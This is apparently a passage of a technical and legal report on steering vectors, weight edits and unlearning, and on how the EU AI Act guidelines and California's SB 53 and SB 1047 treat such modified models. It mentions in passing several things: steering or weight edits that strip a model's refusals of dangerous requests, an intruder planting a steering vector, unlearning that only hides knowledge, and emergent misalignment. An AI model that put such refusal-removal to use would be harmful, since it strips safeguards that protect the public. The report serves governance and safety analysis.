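Here v̂ᵢ is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1, so the edit changes the output only in the steering direction. The vector k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀvᵢ, also scaled to length 1, which makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already contributes most along vᵢ. The number λᵢ sets the strength of the edit. It is positive if the component's average output points along vᵢ, negative if it points the other way, and zero if the alignment is too weak to pass a threshold. All three are calculated from formulas, without gradient steps.

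In the 2×2 example, with v = (0, 1) and λ = 0.5, the vector k̂ is also (0, 1). The edit leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.2), whereas steering would move both outputs by the same amount. A model edited this way is therefore a new model with its own behaviour, and tests of the steered version don't carry over to it.

Sun and colleagues compared models edited with Steer2Edit to three steering methods at matched performance on other tasks. On average, Steer2Edit did better than the strongest of the three by 12.2% in shortening reasoning, 9.8% in truthfulness and 17.2% in safety, with safety measured by how often a model kept refusing harmful requests under attack. The edits for shorter reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers, while the truthfulness edits were mostly in a few attention heads. Some of the advantage may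 come from tuning, since Steer2Edit has three adjustable settings and the main results are for its best configurations. The first round of the search for settings alone covers 125 combinations, although the full search takes only minutes per model.

All the components of one type in a layer share the same v̂, so their edits combine into a rank-one change to the full matrix, which has the same form as a ROME edit. An auditor who finds such a change in many layers would need the developer's record to learn that it began as a steering vector.

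### Steering vectors made by training

Averaging activations requires no loss function or gradients. A developer can instead freeze all the weights, start the vector at zero and adjust it by gradient descent until the model does better at some task. Sinii and colleagues did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of example answers. They inserted one vector after each layer of four language models. Each model wrote several solutions to every maths problem, a program rewarded those with the correct final answer, and the training software updated only the vectors. They then repeated the procedure with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training and testing on GSM8K.

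| Model | Original | Vectors only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the vectors beat full fine-tuning by 6.9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell short by 1.6 to 5.3 points on the other three models. Two of the original models scored near zero, which probably exaggerates the gains. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box, so training likely raised scores partly by teaching that format. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the reasoning skills, but this depends on their working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what a model already contains.

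For classification, the size of the change matters more than its explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors held about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 0.002% of the model's parameters, yet they achieved most of what full fine-tuning did. They were constant and applied to every token, so a developer could save them as biases without changing the steered model's behaviour.

In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. It worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt for the original model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A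 rule based on method would classify the vector as training and the added word as prompting, even though they produce much of the same gain. The overlap was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and vectors at earlier layers worked differently.

Training a steering vector can take far more computation than its size suggests, because the whole model has to run during training. Sinii and colleagues used 128 prompts with 16 solutions each for every gradient step. At the maximum length of about 4,000 tokens, generating the solutions for one step with a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. Computing a difference vector from 200 texts of 100 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations in total. The two vectors would be the same size on disk, so the file doesn't show how much computation went into it.

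Similar results hold for image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that training only steering vectors in the image model SD3.5-M produced larger gains than those of two versions whose weights had been trained by reinforcement learning, one to write legible text in images and the other to score well on a measure of human preference. The vectors matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples, less closely, and they recovered less of its improvement than a LoRA module of the same size did.

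Researchers disagree about how to classify vectors found by optimisation. Ostermann and colleagues treat them as a kind of steering, alongside vectors taken from activation differences and feature dictionaries. Afdideh and colleagues don't list them separately, but classify the closest method, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains small functions that alter a frozen model's activations, as a parametric update. "Training" more naturally describes how these vectors are made, because the developer runs gradient descent on data, even if the finished vectors are applied as steering.

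### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also steer a model only while it is being trained. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this in fine-tuning, training on a stronger model's outputs, and reinforcement learning. The vectors change the activations used to calculate the gradients, and so change the update to the weights. One reason to do this is that reinforcement learning gives little guidance when all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong.

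In its 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery, Anthropic used steering during training to prevent an unwanted trait. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations in which the staff flatter the customers. Ordinary training would shift the weights towards flattery, because that lowers the loss. If the software adds a flattery vector during training, the model already predicts the flattering replies fairly well, so shifting the weights towards flattery lowers the loss by less. The company removes the vector after training, and the finished model should flatter less than it would have without the steering.

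If a constant vector v is added with strength α during fine-tuning, removing it at the end is the same as subtracting αv from a bias in the fine-tuned model. The released weights therefore depend on the vector, even though the inference code contains no steering. An auditor who examined only the released product would miss this, so the record of the fine-tuning run should include the vector, its strength and the training steps during which it was active.

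### A record form with six entries

Afdideh and colleagues' taxonomy can serve as a form for recording all these changes. It describes a change by its mechanism (what changes), goal, data, persistence (how long the change lasts), scope (how much of the model's structure it affects) and model type. They illustrate the need with a medical system whose log entry records only that the model "was fine-tuned on recent hospital data". An auditor can't tell from this entry whether the original weights changed, or whether the model learned new clinical guidelines or looks them up while running.

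The table shows the completed form for four kinds of change and for a steering vector saved as a bias. The model type in every row is a large language model. "Parameter composition" is the taxonomy's term for combining models or transforming their parameters mathematically.

| Change | Mechanism | Goal | Data | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on maths | Parametric update | Task specialisation | Large labelled set | Permanent, scheduled or ad hoc | Whole model |
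| ROME edit of one fact | Parameter composition | Knowledge update | Small labelled set | Permanent, ad hoc | Partial |
| RMU unlearning | Parametric update | Remove knowledge | Forget set | Permanent, ad hoc | Partial |
| Brevity vector in the inference code | Activation-space manipulation | Behaviour control | Small labelled or unlabelled set | Transient | Activation space |
| The same vector saved as a bias | Parameter composition | Behaviour control | Small labelled or unlabelled set | Permanent, ad hoc | Partial |

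The taxonomy has no row for the last case, so the entries for that case follow from the definitions. Saving the vector as a bias changes the mechanism, persistence and scope, but not the model's outputs. Someone who compared the two records without knowing that the changes are equivalent would think they were very different.

"Transient" is the most misleading of these labels. It is accurate for the activations, which the software discards after each run, but the software adds the vector again on every request, so users may experience the same altered behaviour for years. Afdideh and colleagues partly anticipate this with another label, "version-persistent", for stored items that shape every run without changing the parameters, and they list stores of steering vectors as an example. They also advise developers to document the persistence of the parameters separately from that of the wider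 system, and to classify what they built instead of copying the technique's typical entry. A brevity vector in permanent use should therefore have two entries, "transient" for the model's internal state and "version-persistent" for the system.

The mechanism entry needs a similar split for trained vectors. One line should state how the developer obtained the vector, such as by averaging or gradient descent, and another should state how the vector acts on the model, through the inference code or a bias. Otherwise, a vector trained with thousands of gradient steps could have the same record as one computed by a few minutes of averaging.

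The six entries also leave out the details needed to reproduce the change. For steering, these are the vector file, the layer, the tokens, the strength, any condition that switches the vector on, and the version of the inference code. The record should also include the checksum of the weights the developer made the vector for, because a vector can behave differently on a closely related model. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to the Instruct version of that model, they kept 94% of the gain that the Instruct version got from its own vectors. But vectors moved from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the Instruct model worse at maths than it was without them. A developer who updates the weights of a steered model therefore has to test the combination again, even if the vector is unchanged.

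## Applying the European Union's rules on training compute and modified models

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's obligations after changing a general-purpose model depend mainly on who made the change and how much computation it took, so a complete record contains both facts. Orrick's legal analysis *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself does not specify who must comply after someone modifies a model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines provide the detailed answers.

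The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after the power to impose fines took effect in August 2026.

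The July 2025 text still appears to be current. In May 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update from July, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. It also covers the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, and lists no change to the rules on modified general-purpose models.

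### Changes by the original provider

Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. "Any subsequent development" by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The model therefore remains the same in law if its provider edits facts into it, saves a steering vector in its weights or runs NPO on it.

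The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one pre-training run as one model. It explains on its AI Act Service Desk website that providers constantly make small changes to released models, and sometimes larger ones that they market as new models. The Commission finds it hard, for now, to draw a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, and treating all the versions as one model at least gives providers certainty.

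Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because later versions count as the same model, this deadline may also apply to a version released today. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

Exact unlearning requires a new large pre-training run, so it starts a new lifecycle under the wording of paragraph 23, while approximate unlearning with the same aim does not.

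A change within the same lifecycle can still create obligations for the provider. The provider must keep its technical documentation current, including evaluation results, so it needs to add an entry when an edit changes those results. It must also monitor the model's total training compute after release. If the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

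The rules are less clear about live steering. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. A provider could argue that a vector in the inference code belongs to the system, and the guidelines do not address this. Documenting the vector with the model is safer, because the provider could get the same outputs by saving it as a bias in the model.

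A provider might also try to leave the systemic-risk category through unlearning. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the category, and the provider can rebut it by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. But under paragraph 40, the Commission does not accept the argument that safety mitigations have removed the systemic risk. Unlearning hazardous biology looks like such a mitigation, so a model that loses its knowledge of virology but otherwise matches the most advanced models would probably keep its classification. This is an interpretation, since paragraph 40 does not mention unlearning. A provider could reply that permanently removing a capability differs from filtering a model's outputs, but it would then have to show that the capability is gone.

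### Changes by another company

It can be hard to decide who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface, the customer chooses the data but the provider holds the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. By the same reasoning, a customer who sets a steering strength in the provider's interface is probably not the modifier, while a customer who edits a downloaded copy is.

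Under the main test, in paragraph 62, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 adds the indicative criterion that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model used. If they cannot estimate it either, paragraph 64 replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one, a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

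For interventions that use little compute, the main uncertainty is how strictly to read the one-third threshold, which is described as "indicative". The European Commission's general FAQ presents this figure as if it were the whole test. Under the wording of the guidelines, however, a low-compute modification that significantly changed a model's capabilities would still meet the test in paragraph 62. The compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) read the text this way in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, treating paragraph 62 as the overarching rule. In favour of a stricter reading, paragraph 63 has no sentence allowing exceptions, whereas paragraph 20, which concerns the separate 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, expressly allows them in both directions. A modifier who relies on the one-third figure alone is probably safe for now, but the text does not guarantee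 it.

For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider takes on limited duties. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data used in the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the consultation draft of the guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if its compute pushed the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. This rule would have stopped companies from escaping the threshold by dividing a large training effort between them. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits it. A company could now take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 2 × 10²⁴ more, and end up above 10²⁵ while using less than a quarter of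 the original compute.

Companies that modify a model purely for internal use should normally have no provider duties, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, processes essential to a service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. CERRE warns that a back-office model can gradually come to support a customer-facing service, which would end the exemption.

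### What counts as training compute

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines defines training compute in two ways, although paragraph 63 refers readers to paragraph 115 for the definition. For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

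Cumulative training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even for samples the developer discarded. When a developer merges several models, the compute used to produce each model's weights also counts. Providers may leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one imitates, and auxiliary models such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning.

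These paragraphs do not mention weight edits, activation steering or unlearning. The table therefore gives an interpretation of them, not the Commission's stated position.

| Change | Compute directly contributing to parameter updates | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit (ROME, MEMIT) | Counts, probably including the search for target vectors | Counts |
| Steering vector added at run time | Does not count | Arguably counts if the vector improves capabilities |
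| The same vector saved as a bias | Counts, probably including the work of finding the vector | Counts |
| Unlearning by gradient descent | Counts | Probably counts, despite the wording of recital 111 |

For a weight edit, the closed-form calculation clearly contributes to the update, as does the search for the target vector, which is an input to the formula. Whether the compute for training auxiliary networks counts is less clear. MEND's second network and the sparse autoencoders that supply some steering vectors resemble reward models, so a provider could reasonably exclude the compute for training them, even when it exceeds the compute for the rest of the intervention.

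The two definitions differ most for live steering. A vector in the inference code updates no stored parameter, so its training compute is zero under the narrower definition, even if the developer used thousands of gradient steps to find it. If the developer saves the vector as a bias, those same steps contribute to a parameter update and could count. The cumulative definition depends less on this choice. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors that greatly improved models' maths scores, and the cumulative definition could cover such vectors in either form.

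The boundary is hard to apply to the looping fix from the introduction, which GPT-6 Astra calculated from texts it had generated. For a model with systemic risk, paragraph 120 would suggest counting the computation that produced those texts if they were not public, although strictly the paragraph concerns data on which a model is trained. Astra's own training would not count. For a small model like Qwen3.5-0.8B, only the narrower definition applies, and it is doubtful that generating the texts contributed "directly" to the update.

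### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model

For large language models of the usual kind, the guidelines allow the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to calculate the gradients. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took

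6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the one-third criterion is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An unlearning run on 10 million tokens uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is 500,000 times less than the criterion. When a modifier fine-tunes the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so the modification crosses the line only if it processes a third as many tokens as the original training. Here that means five trillion tokens.

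The same method gives rough figures for other interventions on this model.

| Change | Compute (FLOP) | Times below the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging activations on 200 texts of 100 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 750 million |
| Unlearning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 100,000 |
| Training steering vectors by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 460 |

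The averaging needs no gradients, so it uses two operations per parameter per token instead of six. The MEMIT figure assumes 25 gradient steps per fact and 200 tokens per step. The last row uses the batch size from Sinii and colleagues' experiments, assumes every solution reaches its maximum length, and counts both generating the solutions and training on them. The last two figures are somewhat high because the software does not need gradients for the frozen weights.

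How a modifier classifies these changes hardly matters under the one-third criterion, because none of them comes close to the threshold under any of the definitions. Classification could matter if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the substitute threshold is only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about seven times the figure for the trained steering vectors. A longer training run could exceed it, and the result would then depend on whether the modifier saved the vectors in the weights or added them at run time.

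### Whether unlearning "enhances" a model

Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes the computation used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Unlearning is meant to reduce a capability, so a literal reading would exclude it from the total, along with any training that only teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The guidelines favour counting compute used for unlearning. Paragraph 119 quotes the recital and then adds that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, with no condition about its purpose. The recital's list also begins with the word "includes", so it need not be complete. On balance, unlearning by gradient descent should count, though the Commission has not specifically confirmed this. Counting it also makes the rule easier to enforce, because a regulator can check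 whether a run changed the weights much more easily than it can check what the developer intended. If unlearning were exempt, a developer could apply that label to a run that suppressed one skill and improved several others.

The words "prior to deployment" also make it unclear whether changes made after release count. But under the guidelines, providers should monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which would make little sense if later training did not count.

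So far the puzzle has almost no effect on compute totals. The unlearning run in the example adds less than a millionth to the model's total, and the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. The puzzle would matter only if developers ran unlearning at roughly the scale of pre-training.

### The objection that cheap changes can be dangerous

A compute criterion misses any change that uses little compute but has major effects. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour well beyond the training task, and to attacks that do great harm with small interventions. They argue that regulators cannot establish that a modification is harmless from the size of the dataset or the number of changed parameters. They were responding to the consultation draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third figure,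 so their objection still applies.

They consider treating all fine-tuning as substantial until tests show otherwise, but conclude that this would burden companies that lack the capacity to run such tests. They instead propose keeping the one-third criterion and adding "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. The modifier would become a provider if either the compute or the scan indicated a substantial change. For example, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not, however little compute it used.

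This test would give quite different results from the compute criterion for model editing, activation steering and unlearning. According to Endal and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg count jailbreaking a model by manipulating its parameters as a substantial modification. A weight edit that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests would qualify, although it uses negligible compute. Live steering resembles system prompts (standing instructions to a model), which Hacker and Holweg normally treat as insubstantial unless the instructions introduce a major risk. Unlearning that only lowered a risk would not qualify either.

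Consequence scanning is weak because it depends on someone foreseeing the consequence. Emergent misalignment worries researchers because it was hard to predict from the training data. A modifier also has a reason not to look hard for major risks, since finding one would make it a provider. The scan would therefore catch changes with an obviously dangerous purpose or dataset more reliably than accidental side effects. Only tests of the changed model, such as the behavioural measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, can reveal those side effects.

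The Commission wanted a criterion that is simple and easy to check, partly because of the number of companies that have to apply it. It made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original compute, describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking, and leaves room to change its approach.

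The guidelines also justify giving full duties to anyone who makes a large modification to a systemic-risk model on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee its effect. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its own risk assessment. If so, a company that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model ought to examine beforehand what an edit that takes little compute could do, such as removing refusals or restoring unlearned knowledge. The guidelines do not spell this out, and it would not help with models below the systemic-risk level, whose providers have no duty to assess such risks.

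Endal and colleagues describe two ways to proceed until the Commission gives more guidance. Under the conservative approach, a developer treats every adaptation as a possible trigger for provider duties and documents it. Under the pragmatic approach, the developer accepts those duties only when the modification passes the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, which saves work but may require a stronger justification later. One IT company in their examples, which builds chatbots on GPT-4 using prompts and document retrieval, concluded that it was not a model provider but kept technical documentation anyway. For weight edits and unlearning, the conservative approach adds little work because the developer needs most of the same records to reproduce the change.

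A company that modifies a model but stays below the threshold may still be liable under other laws, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model can count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. They recommend keeping the base model so that testers can tell whether a harmful output came from the original or the modification.

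### When the model is part of a high-risk system

A change too small to make someone a new model provider may still count as a substantial modification if the model is part of a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. This test does not depend on compute. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, and a third party that made the change becomes its provider. After the Digital Omnibus, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

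CERRE lists "unlearning interventions", along with fine-tuning and distillation, among the model changes that may alter a high-risk system's risk profile. It does not mention steering, but it gives a similar example in which an HR department uses the vendor's settings to change a recruitment tool's scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed. Adjusting the strength of a steering vector could have the same effect.

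In another example, a hospital feeds one system's risk scores into two others. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but it may also move them outside the range that the makers of the other two systems used for validation. A weight edit could cause the same problem, so testing only the edited model may not be enough.

A change that the initial assessment foresaw is not a substantial modification, so providers can reduce their burden by planning ahead. A company that expects to update facts by weight editing every month could describe the method, its limits and the accompanying tests in that assessment. CERRE also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. Such checks would suit weight editing because each edit can disturb the effects of earlier ones. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft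 were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the report appeared, and they have an interest in light rules for updates. The proposal for periodic checks is more credible because it would add to these companies' obligations.

### What systemic-risk providers must do after a change

Providers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether or not a change counts as training. The European Commission expects them to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, and to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's lifecycle. The guidelines do not list those decisions. Releasing a version after an unlearning run, or switching on a steering vector for all users, would plausibly count if the change could affect dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

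Providers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories set out their risk assessment in a model report for the AI Office. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, or another development, has seriously undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. Providers that do not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that they meet the Act's requirements.

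Suppose a provider uses a steering vector to make a systemic-risk model more likely to follow instructions. The vector does not change the stored parameters and adds almost nothing to the compute total. If it also makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, the provider has to revise its earlier risk assessment, which no longer describes the product people are using.

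## Applying US state laws and developers' own rules on modified models

The EU's guidelines use a compute figure to help decide when a modified model has a new provider. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the models trained with the most compute. All three laws require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of such a model, but none defines the phrase, so developers have more say in what counts than they do under the EU's guidelines. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

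### Who has duties under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which AGORA's copy of the statute defines as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the 10²⁶-operation threshold. A company that edits a downloaded frontier model with 10¹⁸ operations has not used that much itself. On the most natural reading, it has no duties under SB 53, regardless of how the edit changes the model.

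The statute's definition of a developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used". This weighs against calling the editor a developer, because the editor did not carry out the original training. Someone could still argue that the editor is the developer of a frontier model, because the statute counts the original training run towards a model's total and the edited copy is therefore still a frontier model.

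SB 53 therefore has no real equivalent of the EU's downstream modifier. A company that removes the refusals from an open-weight frontier model and releases the result probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report. The original developer doesn't have to publish one either, because it did not release that version.

Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

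### What counts towards the compute threshold

The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The statute does not define "fine-tuning" or "material".

Unlearning by gradient descent is the easiest case because it is a form of fine-tuning. SB 53 has no wording like the AI Act's recital on methods intended to enhance capabilities, so a developer can't exclude an unlearning run by arguing that it removed a capability.

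Most engineers would not call a closed-form weight edit fine-tuning, so it could count only as an "other material modification". The phrase suggests a change comparable in importance to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A ROME edit that corrects one fact hardly qualifies, but 10,000 MEMIT edits or a GROM run that removes a whole field of knowledge might.

Live steering is harder to classify. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A server that runs the weights with a steering vector fits this definition, so a developer who adds a vector arguably modifies the model. But SB 53 also refers to combining a frontier model with "other software", which suggests that some of the code around the weights is not part of the model. The argument that adding a vector modifies the model is harder to make under the EU's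 AI Act, which distinguishes models from systems.

The answers to these questions have little effect on the totals. Suppose a developer has trained a model with a trillion parameters using 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 1% short of the 10²⁶ threshold. Unlearning on 10 million tokens would add about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the developer could repeat the run more than 16,000 times before reaching the threshold. If the model is already above the threshold, a higher total adds no duties.

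### When a modified version needs a new report

The duty to publish a transparency report matters much more in practice. Every frontier developer must report its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A weight edit, a steering vector or an unlearning run would usually change only the release date. A smaller developer could therefore publish a complete report on a substantially modified version without saying what it changed. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

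Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each developer writes this test itself, but must then comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on modified versions, but don't have to write down how they identify them.

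The result for any intervention therefore depends on how the developer's framework defines substantial modification. Suppose a large developer adds a brevity vector to its inference code, and the vector also makes the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. If the definition is based on further training or compute, the developer has no new report to publish. If it is based on safety test results, the developer may have to publish one. If it is based on changes to the weights, the answer would change once the developer saved the vector as a bias. A framework that mentions only training or weights would not cover run-time changes like this one, so developers should include them explicitly.

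The duty applies only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer can therefore send an edited model to outside testers before publishing anything. It also needs no report for steering a model only during safety tests, as in some experiments described in system cards, or for use by its own staff. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

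SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how they manage that risk. If a developer announced that unlearning had removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology when the method had only hidden it, the announcement could be misleading. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined in cybersecurity only hid knowledge. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who had run a relearning test before the announcement would find it easier to rely on that exception.

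### Unauthorised changes

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder edits a model's stored facts about drug doses and a patient is injured as a result, the developer must report the incident.

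Suppose the intruder instead adds a steering vector to the inference code, with the same result. The weights are unchanged, so this is probably not a "modification" of them. The law may still apply, because someone who can insert code between a model's layers probably also has access to the weights on that machine. The developer could reply that the vector, not the access, caused the injury. If the harm is catastrophic, another part of the definition can cover it without any change to the weights. The law generally takes catastrophic harm to mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

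The definition of a model weight is also hard to apply to steering vectors. It covers a numerical parameter in a frontier model that "is adjusted through training" and helps determine the outputs. A steering vector found by averaging and saved as a bias is stored in the model, but training did not adjust it. A court would probably still treat it as a weight, since the definition seems to describe a kind of number and not how each one was produced. It is less certain that a court would do the same for a vector that was trained by reinforcement learning but is kept in the inference code, outside the model.

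An unauthorised edit that the developer finds before anyone is hurt is not an incident under this part of the definition. Large developers' frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, but the statute does not mention steering vector files or inference code. A developer that steers its models in production should protect those files and that code in the same way.

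### How SB 1047 separated fine-tuning from other changes

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, distinguished more explicitly between kinds of modification. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The bill still shows what happens when duties depend on the method of modification.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". The bill also used a broader term, "post-training modification", for changing a model's capabilities by any means. Its examples included fine-tuning, giving the model tools, removing safeguards, and combining it with other software.

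Gradient-based unlearning fits the definition of fine-tuning. Live steering does not change the weights, so it falls outside that definition, but it could be a post-training modification. A steering vector that only made answers more formal might not qualify, because it would change the model's propensities and not its capabilities. A vector that suppressed refusals probably would qualify, because the bill listed removing safeguards as an example.

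Closed-form edits are harder to classify because the definition mentions data but not gradients. GROM, which calculates its change directly from the forget and retain data, arguably fits the definition better than ROME does.

The table applies both California texts to the interventions. The entries are interpretations, since neither text mentions these techniques by name.

| Change | Counts towards SB 53's compute total | Modifies "model weights" under SB 53 | Category under SB 1047 |
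|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit (ROME, MEMIT) | If material | Yes | Probably not fine-tuning |
| Steering vector in the inference code | Unclear | Probably not | Not fine-tuning |
| The same vector saved as a bias | If material | Probably | Fine-tuning if gradient descent on data produced the vector, otherwise unclear |
| Unlearning by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| Closed-form unlearning (GROM) | If material | Yes | Unclear |

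SB 1047 would have classified modified copies of a covered model (one above the bill's thresholds) by whether the modification was fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" would have been a "covered model derivative", however little the change cost. Before training began, the original developer would have needed a safety protocol describing how it would test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and how it assessed the risks of post-training modifications. SB 53 has no similar requirement to test for what others might do to a model.

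The bill treated a copy fine-tuned with less compute as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill counted a model with a cheap weight edit as a derivative, but a model changed by a cheap unlearning run using gradient descent was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The drafters probably did not intend this, since cheap fine-tuning can remove safeguards as effectively as a weight edit can.

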